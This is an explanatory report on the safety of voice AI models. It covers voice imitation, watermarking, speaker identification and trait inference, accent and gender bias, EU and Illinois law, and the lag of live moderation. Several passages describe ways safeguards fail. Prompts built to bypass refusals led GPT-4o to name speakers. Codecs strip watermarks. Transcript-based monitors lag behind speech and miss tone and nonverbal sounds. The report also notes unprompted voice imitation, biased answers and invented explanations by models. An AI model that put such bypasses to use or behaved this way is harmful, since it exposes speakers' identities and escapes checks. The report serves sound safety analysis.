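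OpenAI withdrew Sky but denied that it was an imitation. It said the voice was the natural speaking voice of another professional actress, whom it had cast before contacting Johansson. It withheld the actress's name to protect her privacy. The Washington Post reviewed casting records and recordings that supported this account, and the actress's agent said that nobody had mentioned Johansson or the film to her. Researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with the voices of about 600 actresses for NPR. They found Johansson's voice more similar to Sky than 98% of the others, though their software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell even closer.

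There is good evidence that OpenAI didn't clone Johansson's recordings, but it doesn't settle whether the company valued the resemblance when it chose Sky or presented it to the public. That question may matter legally. In 1988, a US appeals court ruled for the singer Bette Midler against Ford, whose advertising agency had hired a sound-alike after she turned down a commercial. No voice-match classifier could have prevented either dispute. A developer could instead use the same kind of embedding to compare candidate presets with the voices of well-known people before release.

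### Voice control in full-duplex models

OpenAI reports much less about voice control in GPT-Live. After the first round of red teaming, it called the model "policy-compliant by default" on voice cloning and impersonation. This is encouraging, because a model that keeps to its own voice without safety training or external filters is safer than one that depends on a classifier. But OpenAI gives no figures, and its wording suggests that testers asked the model to imitate people, whereas GPT-4o's outburst happened unprompted. A team that made a few hundred attempts would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

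OpenAI doesn't mention a voice-match classifier for GPT-Live either. It says the system checks generated output, which may include the voice, during the conversation, but it describes those checks only as a search for unsafe content.

Kyutai has published a measurement of how consistently its model Moshi keeps its own voice, which is missing for GPT-Live. In *Moshi* (2024), its researchers generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker. They used speaker embeddings to test whether each stretch of Moshi's speech that began after the first 15 seconds was closer to Moshi's own opening words or to the other speaker's. It was closer to Moshi's in 10,249 cases (98.7%) and to the other speaker's in 133 (1.3%). The share closer to Moshi's didn't worsen over time, going from 98.4% for speech starting at 20 to 25 seconds to 99.3% at 40 to 45 seconds. Kyutai concluded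 that using one consistent voice in the final stage of training is enough to keep the model to that voice.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The other speaker was synthetic, and the researchers don't mention including the coughs or road noise that OpenAI linked to GPT-4o's failures. They break down results over time only up to 45 seconds, although Moshi can hold a conversation for five minutes. Some of the 133 cases may be mistakes by the embedding model, and a voice that drifted partway toward the other speaker's would still count as Moshi's own. Still, the test measures how often the model itself goes wrong, a rate OpenAI has not published for either of its models.

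Kyutai also tested whether a model could reproduce a recording from its training data, including the speaker's voice. The test used a 16-second segment that occurred very often in the data. A model trained on the raw data produced the segment in up to 0.19% of unprompted generations and in more than 98% of generations when prompted with its first three seconds. A model trained after Kyutai removed frequently repeated segments never reproduced it. Cleaning the data is a simple defense against reproducing the most repeated recordings, but the test doesn't cover voices that occur only a few times.

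### Live translation and open-weight models

Some products deliberately copy a speaker's way of talking. OpenAI said in 2024 that Voice Engine kept a speaker's accent when translating, so a sample from a French speaker produced English with a French accent. Google advertised that its live translation through headphones, introduced in December 2025, would keep each speaker's tone, emphasis and cadence. This helps listeners follow who is speaking and in what mood, but it also makes the output sound more like the speaker's own voice.

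*Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists among its limitations voices that shift after long pauses and voices that get "stuck" when several people talk in quick succession. The second problem implies that the translator should normally change voices with the speaker, so a rule that permits only one preset voice wouldn't fit it. A classifier would need a separate reference for each person and would have to distinguish a permitted echo of someone's manner from a copy of their voice. Google doesn't say where it draws that line or how often the output resembles the speaker. For risks and mitigations, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the underlying model.

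The safeguards on commercial assistants also depend on the developer running the model. Users of an open-weight model run it themselves, so they can leave out any classifier. Several such models accept a voice sample as an ordinary input. Coqui's XTTS-v2, a text-to-speech model, needs a sample of about six seconds. Nvidia's PersonaPlex, a full-duplex model built on Moshi and released in January 2026, takes a voice sample and a written description of the role it should play. A fraudster who wants a cloned voice that can hold a conversation therefore doesn't need to defeat ChatGPT's voice-match classifier. That safeguard mainly protects ChatGPT's own users from accidents and keeps OpenAI's service from becoming the easiest tool for impersonation.

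### How watermarks work

Because developers may not prevent every imitation, they can also mark synthetic speech so that it can be recognized later. An audio watermark is a pattern that people can't hear but a matching detector can find. In 2023, Google described how SynthID watermarks music. It converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, adds the pattern, and converts the result back into sound. The detector can identify which parts of a recording contain the pattern. Google says the watermark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. In 2025, it said that it embeds SynthID in all speech from Gemini's native audio models. OpenAI said in 2024 that it watermarked Voice Engine's output, but it mentions no watermark in its card for GPT-Live.

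Surviving MP3 compression is a fairly easy test for a watermark. Kyutai tried a harder one on speech from Moshi, which it marked with AudioSeal, an open-source watermark from Meta that also alters the finished sound. The researchers passed the marked speech through two neural codecs, programs that compress sound into tokens and rebuild it. One was Mimi, the codec inside Moshi.

| Audio | Detection score, 10 seconds | Detection score, 1 minute |
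|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Watermark, unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Watermark, pink noise added | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Watermark, after the codec RVQGAN | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Watermark, after the codec Mimi | 0.08 | 0.24 |

After a single pass through Mimi, AudioSeal's detector couldn't distinguish marked speech from unmarked speech. Codecs like Mimi save space by discarding whatever isn't needed to rebuild the sound, including a mark that nobody can hear. Someone processing the file can therefore remove the mark without meaning to. These results are for the 2024 version of AudioSeal and don't establish that SynthID would fail in the same way, but any mark added to finished sound faces the same problem.

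An alternative is to mark the choice of tokens while the model is speaking. Kyutai tried to adapt a method that researchers had developed for text. At each step, a secret function of the preceding tokens divides the list of possible next tokens into a favored and an unfavored group, and the model leans slightly toward the favored one. The detector turns the recording back into tokens and counts the favored ones. If a share γ would be favored by chance, and g of T tokens are, the strength of the evidence is

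z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

For example, ten seconds of one of Moshi's eight token streams contains 125 tokens. With γ = ½, about 62 would be favored by chance. Finding 90 gives z ≈ 4.9, which unmarked speech would reach less than once in a million tries.

Marking speech is difficult because converting tokens to sound and back doesn't return the same tokens. Kyutai found that 77% of Mimi's tokens in the first stream survived the round trip, but only 30% in the eighth. When Kyutai also shifted the audio by 40 milliseconds, too little for a listener to notice, the shares fell to 48% and 15%. The detector needs both the token and the one before it to be right. If the two survive independently, the z of 4.9 drops to about 2.9 in the first stream and 0.5 in the eighth, even without a shift, and 0.5 is no evidence of a mark. Kyutai called its attempt a negative result and suggested marking only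 the first, more stable streams, or training the codec to return the same tokens.

Researchers have since made progress on this problem. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) describes a token watermark that is highly detectable in Moshi's speech with very few false alarms, even when the secret function depends on one or two earlier tokens. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (September 2026) describes a watermark in the first four of Moshi's streams. Its researchers tested it much harder than Kyutai tested its own, with up to eight rounds of decoding and re-encoding through Moshi's codec or others. They also tried a rival method, HiPT, at a setting that should have flagged 1% of unmarked speech. It flagged almost all of Moshi's unmarked answers, and HiPT's developers confirmed the fault. A detector with this fault would label human recordings as AI-generated, which could do more damage than missing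 a fake.

Because developers of commercial assistants run the model themselves, they can also store a compact fingerprint of everything it says and later compare a suspicious recording with those fingerprints. Kyutai built such a system for its online demonstration of Moshi. Compressing a recording can't remove the fingerprint, which is stored separately, but the method requires a lasting record of private conversations and can't cover copies of the model that other people run. Watermarks have a similar weakness in open-weight models. Kyutai points out that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its watermark by disabling one line of code.

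### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and to make it detectable as artificial. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones. GPT-Live came out in July, so the December date would apply to it if it was on sale in the EU before 2 August. The later date came from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Jarovsky (2026) writes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,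 whichever is higher. Since 2 December, the Act has also banned systems that generate realistic sexual audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, which covers some uses of a cloned voice.

Article 50(1) of the Act also requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, so a watermark alone doesn't satisfy the Act. In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) names voice assistants as an example and recommends a spoken statement at the start of a conversation, with reminders in longer ones. A distinctive tone isn't enough by itself, nor is a notice in the terms of service or a mark that users can't perceive. Providers may skip the statement if it's obvious that users are dealing with an AI, but the Commission interprets this exception narrowly and says a human-sounding voice makes an AI less obvious. It also expects reminders where users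 may be distressed, which would include the woman in the kitchen.

The Commission requires providers both to mark speech and to give people a way to check the mark. A company that builds a product on someone else's voice model may rely on that model's watermark, but remains responsible for showing that it complies with the law. The accompanying voluntary code of practice asks for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique is currently sufficient for audio, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. Kyutai's results support this. The layers also have different weaknesses. Metadata, for example, is lost when someone re-records a conversation through a microphone.

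About 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic are among those that signed the part for providers. OpenAI has therefore committed to watermarking, although its GPT-Live card from the same month doesn't mention it. It is less certain how much of this applies to live conversations, because the legal standard is robustness "as far as technically feasible" and the Commission's guidelines contain special exceptions for "real-time ephemeral" sessions, which could matter a great deal for speech that nobody records.

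## Refusing to identify speakers or guess their traits

The training that lets a model copy voices can also teach it to recognize speakers. Interviews, lectures and podcasts often contain a person's name close to their voice, as when a host introduces a guest. Linking the two helps the model predict what comes next, so it can learn to do this without anyone intending it to. It can learn to associate voices with groups in the same way, since people with a Glasgow accent probably mention Glasgow more often than other people do.

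A correct guess about a speaker can do harm, for example when someone plays an assistant a recording of an anonymous whistleblower and asks who it is. OpenAI sees a risk of surveillance, and a privacy risk mainly for private individuals and for obscure recordings of public figures. Wrong guesses can also do harm, even if the assistant never says them aloud. If it wrongly assumes that a woman asking about her tablets won't follow a detailed answer, it may give her a vague one, and she may never know why.

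### OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices but to keep identifying the sources of famous quotations. The model should name Abraham Lincoln if a random person says "four score and seven years ago", but refuse to name a celebrity who says a random sentence. The distinction is sensible because anyone can look up a quotation, whereas only the voice identifies the celebrity. It is also hard for the model to apply because one network processes the words and the voice together.

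OpenAI separates guesses about a speaker's traits into two categories. An ungrounded inference is a guess that audio alone can't settle, and OpenAI's examples include race, occupation, religion, politics, personality, intelligence, appearance, gender identity and criminal history. GPT-4o should refuse to say how intelligent a speaker is, for instance. Sensitive trait attribution covers traits that audio could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality. The model should answer questions about these traits but hedge, as in "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent." Neither set of examples includes age, an omission that matters for protecting children.

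| GPT-4o test | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Complies when it should, as with famous quotations | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Handles questions about traits correctly | 0.60 | 0.84 |

All three scores improved. The model got better at refusing and also answered legitimate questions more often, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the gain.

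The remaining 16% on traits is hard to interpret because it combines errors that differ greatly in seriousness. A model fails this test if it rates someone's intelligence, but also if it won't discuss an accent or names one without hedging. If half the questions called for a refusal, a model could score 0.84 by never judging anyone's intelligence but mishandling 32% of the accent questions, or by handling every accent question correctly but answering 32% of the questions it should have refused.

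OpenAI doesn't give the number of recordings, the languages or the number of attempts per recording. If the 0.98 came from 50 recordings, one failed, and the true failure rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a user who tried 35 times would have about an even chance of getting a name. Real attempts aren't independent, but a persistent user can learn from each refusal. Readers also can't tell whether GPT-4o could recognize the voices in the test. If it couldn't, refusing to name them didn't protect the speakers.

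OpenAI has published no scores for GPT-Live on identifying speakers or guessing their traits. Its red teamers covered both in 2026, but OpenAI doesn't say what they found or whether the 2024 rules still apply.

### Independent tests of the refusals

*The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could identify speakers by voice when prompted to bypass its refusals. The researchers collected 150 clips of each of 12 public figures from videos released after the model's training data ended, and removed any clip that GPT-4o could attribute from the transcript alone. With instructions designed to bypass the safeguard, GPT-4o refused between 1.5% and 16.1% of requests, depending on the speaker. When it answered, it was right 100% of the time for Donald Trump, 64.4% for Barack Obama, 35.7% for the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and 11.5% for the poet Ocean Vuong.

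The perfect score for Trump may partly reflect a tendency to guess his name. But the model couldn't have named a dozen people this often by chance, so post-training had hidden the ability without removing it. *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), a test of speech understanding across Southeast Asia, similarly reports that GPT-4o refused 89.5% of the speaker-recognition questions and answered the rest correctly. The risk of being identified is probably smaller for private people, whose voices rarely appear in training data next to their names.

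In *HearSay Benchmark*, the broadest test of trait guessing, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about eight traits, using 22,064 clips of real speech, mostly from public lectures. They took the correct answers from biographies and public records. Refusals don't count as correct answers, so the two percentages in each cell below can't add up to more than 100.

| Trait (correct / refused, %) | GPT-4o Audio | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Omni-Flash |
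|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4 / 63 | 94 / 1 | 96 / 0 |
| Age | 3 / 26 | 39 / 0 | 21 / 1 |
| Accent | 6 / 54 | 54 / 1 | 28 / 0 |
| Health | 35 / 20 | 45 / 1 | 48 / 2 |
| Education | 21 / 65 | 9 / 29 | 58 / 0 |
| Income | 0 / 94 | 35 / 46 | 61 / 0 |
| Social stratum | 15 / 49 | 47 / 5 | 8 / 0 |
| Weight | 0 / 100 | 39 / 1 | 40 / 0 |

GPT-4o Audio was by far the most cautious of the three, but it didn't follow OpenAI's rules very closely. It refused more than half of the questions about accent, which it should have answered with a hedge. It answered 35% of the questions about education and got 59% of those right, although OpenAI counts socio-economic status among the traits that can't be determined from a voice. Its refusal rate on gender questions understates its caution. If it had guessed at random on the 37% it didn't refuse, it would have scored about 18%, not 4%, so most of those replies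 probably named no gender.

Some models guess speakers' income and education accurately enough to cast doubt on calling those guesses "ungrounded". Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the voice, because models that received only transcripts scored below random guessing. But a text model that replies "I can't tell" also scores below random guessing, which weakens the comparison. Even if the voice carries the information, Qwen3-Omni-Flash was wrong about income in almost four out of ten cases. Developers have reason to refuse whether or not the guesses are accurate, since correct guesses invade the speaker's privacy and wrong ones spread stereotypes.

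Refusals are also uncommon elsewhere. *AudioTrust* (2025) reports leakage rates above 80% for most models on questions about traits such as age and ethnicity. More reasoning can make the problem worse. In the HearSay tests, asking capable models to reason step by step raised their accuracy at inferring accent by 22.1%. In *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025), a system that combined an audio model with a text model inferred private traits better than the other approaches tested. An assistant that hands questions to a stronger model could combine abilities in a similar way, so developers would need to test the two models together.

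### Unequal answers to different voices

OpenAI found no significant drop in GPT-4o's ability in its English-only accent test, but the published comparison pools all 27 human voice samples. If two voices lost 10 points each and the other 25 lost nothing, the average would fall by only 0.7 points.

In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) looked at each accent separately. They used a text-to-speech system to record 120 texts in 24 voices and four speaking styles, and asked two commercial speech-to-speech models a comprehension question about each recording.

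| Correct answers by accent | OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 | Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

OpenAI's and Google's models both made almost twice as many errors with the Mandarin-accented voices as with the American ones. Accuracy also varied between age groups, by 3.2 points for OpenAI's model and 2.5 for Google's. One Google system produced all the voices, so part of the accent gap could come from how it imitates accents. Checks on real speech supported the pattern for open-weight models, but Shamsaie and Modarressi tested the two commercial models only with synthetic voices.

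An assistant can understand everyone equally well and still give some people worse answers. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to three open-weight models in six accents, with a male and a female voice for each, and collected 2,880 answers. On a five-point helpfulness scale, answers to the female voice with an Eastern European accent averaged 3.15, compared with 3.62 for the female voice with a southern British accent. The tone stayed polite, but the less helpful answers were mostly shorter and more generic.

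Accent had no significant effect on average scores overall, but human raters who compared answers side by side judged answers to speakers with Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than answers to speakers with American accents. Each combination of accent and gender relied on one person's voice, so something else about that voice could explain the difference. The models also differed a lot, with only four of the 879 low-rated answers coming from Qwen3-Omni.

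When asked to name a speaker's accent, the same models were right 19.4% of the time, against 16.7% for random guessing, and nearly always answered "American". The accent still influenced their other answers, so a rule about what a model may say about accents would have done little to prevent this.

GPT-4o shows a similar gap between its statements and its behavior. Researchers had 43 synthetic voices say "I consider myself a great construction worker" and asked the model whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female ones. The words were identical, so any difference had to come from the sound of the voices. However, a few different answers would have eliminated the difference between male and female voices, and some variations of the test showed little or no bias.

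Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, ran a much larger test. They played eight models 1,370 recordings, matched so that men and women said the same things, and asked which of two terms fitted the speaker better, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant". If a model gives the stereotypically male term to a share pₘ of the men and p_f of the women, the log odds ratio is

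LOR = ln [ (pₘ / (1 − pₘ)) / (p_f / (1 − p_f)) ]

A score of zero means no difference between men and women. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63 on professions, so if it chose "lawyer" for half of the women, it would choose it for about 65% of the men. When the researchers gave it the same words as text, with a man's or woman's name attached, it scored 0.23, or about 56% of the men. Models that were bad at telling men from women by voice showed almost no bias. Voice generally increased bias, but not in GPT-4o Audio, which consistently declined to state a speaker's gender. Its refusal training may have helped, though the promotion test suggests that it doesn't entirely remove the influence of gender.

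The size and direction of differences between groups of speakers vary from system to system. *VIBE* (2026) measures how far open-ended answers shift with the speaker's accent, and its scores run from 0.56 for one model and task to 27.44 for another. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) cites earlier work in which some speech recognizers made more errors with women and others with men. A developer therefore has to test its own model rather than rely on another company's results.

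Several remedies are possible, but all have drawbacks or open questions. He and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, which means giving a model only the information its task requires. A service that reads out train times could use a cascaded pipeline and never expose the caller's voice to the language model. But for the woman with the tablets, the same choice would remove the unsteadiness that makes her question urgent. Holtermann and colleagues found that altering the pitch of a recording changed how strongly models stereotyped the speaker. Shamsaie and Modarressi trained an add-on for open-weight speech encoders that separates information about meaning, voice and expression while keeping all three. The add-on roughly halved the gaps between groups.

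### When an assistant needs to tell people apart

A shared kitchen assistant may need to tell users apart to read out the right calendar or keep one person's information private. If a woman asks about her medication in the morning and a visitor asks that afternoon what she wanted to know, the assistant should treat the visitor differently from her. It only needs to tell whether the two voices match, not know either person's name. A broad refusal rule can also block this comparison. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reports refusals on speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two clips come from the same person.

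*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 7,107 examples in English and Chinese. In the easier of two conditional tasks, a speaker asks the assistant to keep something "between us". In the harder one, the speaker gives no instruction, and the assistant has to infer that something is private, such as worries about medical results. In both, the assistant should answer the original speaker and refuse anyone else.

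| Correct decisions, English | Speaker asks for secrecy | Assistant must infer it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, audio | 76% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, audio | 66% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text with speakers labeled | 88% | 85% |
| Kimi-Audio | 50% | 50% |
| Kimi-Audio after training on the task | 84% | 78% |

In tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash made the right decision on the harder task 85% of the time when labels identified the speaker, but 55% when it had to identify the speaker by sound. Guessing would give 50%. These results suggest that the main obstacle is voice processing, although the researchers suggest that it is common sense. Similar voices lowered the model's score on the easier task from 66% to 61%. Such an assistant would therefore be least able to protect one person's secrets from another when their voices are alike, as with sisters or a mother and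 her grown daughter.

Assistants also have to ignore speech that isn't meant for them. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* describes Proactive Audio, a preview feature that makes the model respond only to queries directed at the device. Google gives no error rate there and doesn't say whether the model relies on the wording, the loudness or the user's voice. Learning the main user's voice would probably reduce errors like GPT-Live's replies to background speakers, but it would require some kind of voice profile.

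A model can also refuse to reveal a bystander's words while still having access to them. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes training two open-weight models to refuse questions about what bystanders had said. Refusals rose from 45% to 92% for one and from 48% to 96% for the other. But when the researchers removed the option "I don't know" from a multiple-choice version, Qwen-2.5-Omni still picked the right answer 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A differently worded request might therefore reveal what the bystander said.

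### Recognizing a child's voice

A question can be harmless from an adult but risky from a child. *VoxSafeBench* gives the example of how to replace a ceiling light bulb. It reports that strong text models respond appropriately when told "The speaker is a child", so they already have the relevant knowledge. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test, using seven everyday situations with matching adult and child voices, and reports that audio models tend to neglect the vocal cue to the speaker's age.

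Models are also unreliable at estimating age. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children under 13 to three models. Depending on the test, the models put the children above that age in 2.5% to 42.5% of their responses. Every model that gave ages judged some children aged 5 to 11 to be over 18. All the speakers were children, so the results don't show how often a model would mistake an adult for a child and restrict its answers.

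Two of the failures came from the system around the model. In one, a software library silently encoded the audio twice, and the model estimated that children aged 5 to 10 were in their thirties and forties and made up explanations for these estimates. In the other, the provider replaced a model with a successor that refused nearly every question about age and never gave an age. A company that relied on the old model to protect children would have lost that protection without warning because of the new model's stricter privacy safeguard.

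A developer could reduce this conflict by having a separate classifier estimate age and send the assistant only a signal to be careful, while the assistant still refuses to tell anyone how old a speaker sounds. But the classifier would have to analyze every user's voice to find the children, and many people object to this kind of hidden inference. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by Holtermann and colleagues, 43.6% said they would avoid voice systems that inferred traits such as gender or ethnicity to shape responses. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-Live estimates a speaker's age from sound.

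### What the law says about voiceprints

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, in force since 2008, is one of the most heavily litigated biometric laws. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly lists a "voiceprint" as a biometric identifier, along with fingerprints and face scans. According to He and colleagues, a company needs informed written consent before it collects one, and individuals can sue for fixed damages. The definition excludes demographic data and physical descriptions such as height and weight, so a guess that a speaker is a heavy 60-year-old man is not in itself a biometric identifier. US employment law could still apply if a company used the guess in hiring.

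It is less clear when a recording becomes a voiceprint. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that a federal judge let an Illinois woman's case against Meta proceed in 2026 because the two sides still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her. *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a judge in a separate California case dismissed the claims against Meta after finding that the plaintiff had authorized the use of his voice data. Speech-to-speech models raise the same question because they process details that can identify a speaker, even if nobody asks them to.

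Household recognition carries more legal risk because its purpose is to tell people apart by voice. Levine (2025) reports in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* that a federal judge has certified a class of Illinois residents for whom Amazon created an Alexa Voice ID. As of early October 2026, the case had not settled, and mediation was scheduled for 29 October.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection, under Article 9, to biometric data when a company uses it to identify a person uniquely. An assistant that compares voices to recognize family members comes much closer to that description than one that only answers what it hears. The EU's AI Act also bans inferring people's emotions at work or in education, with narrow exceptions such as medical use. He et al. simulated a workplace and instructed GPT-4o to refuse requests to infer emotions. The model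 always refused when it had only a transcript, but when it could hear the speaker, it refused for 43.1% of 174 clips.

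## Detecting and stopping harmful speech during a conversation

Training doesn't prevent every bad answer, so developers also run separate programs that check conversations as they happen. In a live call, the user can already hear the answer while such a program is still checking it, and the program may have only a transcript to work from.

### One question and two sets of filters

In 2024, software transcribed each spoken request to Advanced Voice Mode, and OpenAI's moderation classifier searched the text for harmful language. If a user asked for something erotic or violent, the system blocked the answer, because OpenAI thought such speech could be more evocative or harmful than the same words on a screen. The classifier also checked a transcript of each reply, and the system blocked replies in certain high-severity categories.

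Neither transcript would have raised an alarm in her case. Her question contains no harmful words, and the answer "Yes, you can take the rest" is good advice if she means the last two antibiotics in a packet but could be fatal if she means twenty sleeping pills. A person reading the transcript couldn't tell which tablets she meant either.

GPT-Live's filters also check both sides of the conversation, but OpenAI has given them more ways to respond. If the woman added that she wanted to fall asleep and not wake up, the system could steer the model toward asking about her safety, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help as text or end the call. In conversations about self-harm, OpenAI offers crisis helplines vetted by experts. If the user is a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, it may also notify the parent.

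Because the system has several possible responses, it can steer the model on a slight suspicion and save stronger measures for clearer cases. An unnecessary question about how someone is feeling does little harm. Ending the call makes sense when someone asks for help with a weapon, but it is hardest to justify for self-harm because it could leave a suicidal user with nobody to talk to. OpenAI reserves ending calls for "higher-risk cases" but doesn't explain whether the risk is to the user or to other people. It also hasn't published how quickly GPT-Live's checks react, how many dangerous conversations they catch or how often they interrupt harmless ones.

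### How many words the user hears

At 150 words a minute, an assistant speaks 2.5 words a second. If a check lags 2.5 seconds behind the voice, the user hears about six words before the system can stop it. "Yes, you can take the rest" is six words long. The delay is only an example, but the calculation works for any system. If r is the speaking rate in words per second, d is the delay of the check and l is how far the model generates audio ahead of playback, the number of words heard is

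n = r × max(0, d − l)

In this example, the user would hear roughly one word with a lead of two seconds and none with a lead of 2.5 seconds or more.

Turn-based models produce speech faster than anyone can listen to it, so generation can run ahead of playback. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide for companies that use its turn-based models, describes a check that runs on every 100 characters of the assistant's transcript and again at the end. OpenAI writes that this check can often stop unsafe speech before the user hears it.

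This works better when the harmful words come later, because the user hears the first words before the check finishes. One hundred characters is about 17 words, or seven seconds of speech. If the model generates speech three times as fast as it plays and the check takes half a second, the result arrives after about 2.8 seconds. By then the user has heard seven words, and the system can withhold the other ten. OpenAI also shows builders how to run the check every 500 characters, which reduces the number of checks, but at the same speeds the user would hear about 29 words before the first result.

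Full-duplex models can't generate audio as far ahead, because their next sound depends on what the user has just said. If the audio were generated three seconds early, the assistant would keep talking for those three seconds even if the user began to cry. OpenAI doesn't publish how far ahead GPT-Live generates audio, but if it were 0.2 seconds, with the same 2.5-second check, the user would still hear about six words before the check could stop the speech.

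A company can give its safety check a lead over the audio by delaying playback. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* explains how to hold the audio, wait for its transcript, and release only what passes the check. If the check fails or takes too long, the software discards the audio and uses a safe fallback. Holding speech for 2.5 seconds would raise the typical response time that Agora measured for GPT-Live from about 1.1 seconds to about 3.6. That is closer to the response time of ChatGPT's original pipeline than to that of Advanced Voice Mode, so the company would give up much of the speed that made the newer designs attractive.

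Delayed playback has two other problems. The software has to decide where to divide the speech, and a pause doesn't always mark the end of an answer. "You can take the rest" might pass as a complete segment just before the model adds "but only if they're antibiotics." Discarded speech also stays in the model's record of the conversation, so the assistant may later refer to a warning that the user never heard.

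A cascaded pipeline avoids most of these problems but slows the conversation. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends it to builders who want to approve an answer before generating any speech.

The delay matters more for short harmful answers than for long ones. An insult or a wrong "yes" can do all its damage in the first six words, before the system can interrupt. Instructions for making a weapon might take several minutes to read aloud, so letting the first six words through does little damage. Live interruption is therefore a reasonable defense against long harmful answers, but preventing short ones depends mainly on the model's training.

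### What a transcript leaves out

OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions on erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o weren't designed to cover nonverbal sounds such as moans, screams and gunshots. It had some evidence that the model refused requests for sound effects in general, which would cover part of the gap. OpenAI also built filters to block music. Those filters presumably analyzed the sound itself, as the voice-match classifier does, because a tune without lyrics has no words to transcribe.

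A transcript also omits both speakers' tone. "Sure, take them all" would read the same as a sarcastic warning or as cheerful permission.

Overlapping speech creates a new problem with full-duplex models. If the woman says, "I could just take them all," and the assistant murmurs "yeah" to show that it is following, she may hear agreement. A check on only the assistant's side of the transcript would find one harmless word. Detecting the danger requires both sides of the transcript and the order in which the words were spoken.

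The transcripts available to companies that use GPT-Live make it difficult to detect and stop harmful speech during a conversation. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* explains that the text arrives unevenly, in fragments that may contain only part of a sentence. Their timestamps are approximate, and nothing marks the end of a speaker's turn. A check that acts on each fragment will sometimes raise an alarm over half a sentence, while one that waits for more text lets the assistant say more before the check can act.

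Transcripts can also be late or wrong. OpenAI warns that in the turn-based interface, the model may begin its answer before the transcript of the user's question arrives. It advises builders to treat that transcript as a rough guide, because the model may have interpreted the sound differently. For example, if the transcript turns a question about tablets into one about "the rest of the peas," the classifier checks a different question from the one the model answers. Interrupted answers don't keep a final transcript, so a check that runs only on finished answers could miss them.

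One remedy is to analyze the sound as well as the transcript. OpenAI sends copies of the incoming and outgoing audio to a company's server, where a separate program could detect a scream, slurred speech or crying. But the checks OpenAI suggests use only transcripts, and it hasn't specified whether ChatGPT's own checks use audio or transcripts.

### Noise, echo and interruptions

In 2024 OpenAI listed "audio robustness" among GPT-4o's unresolved problems. It reported anecdotal evidence that the model's safety weakened when the incoming audio was poor, noisy or full of echoes, and when users interrupted the model, intentionally or not. OpenAI said its remedies for such problems were at an early stage or still in development.

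OpenAI didn't explain the cause, but three explanations are plausible, and all three could apply at once. Noise can garble the transcript, so the classifier checks the wrong words. Noise can also make a request sound unlike the recordings used to train the model to refuse. Interruptions leave half-finished answers in the conversation, and the model may have been trained on few of those.

Billa's experiments suggest that loud background chatter can make a model worse at recognizing a speaker's mood, but Billa didn't test whether it also weakens refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, which tests how well a model handles the flow of a spoken conversation. Smoother conversations should have fewer broken turns, which may help safety indirectly, but a model that yields to every interruption could still answer a dangerous question.

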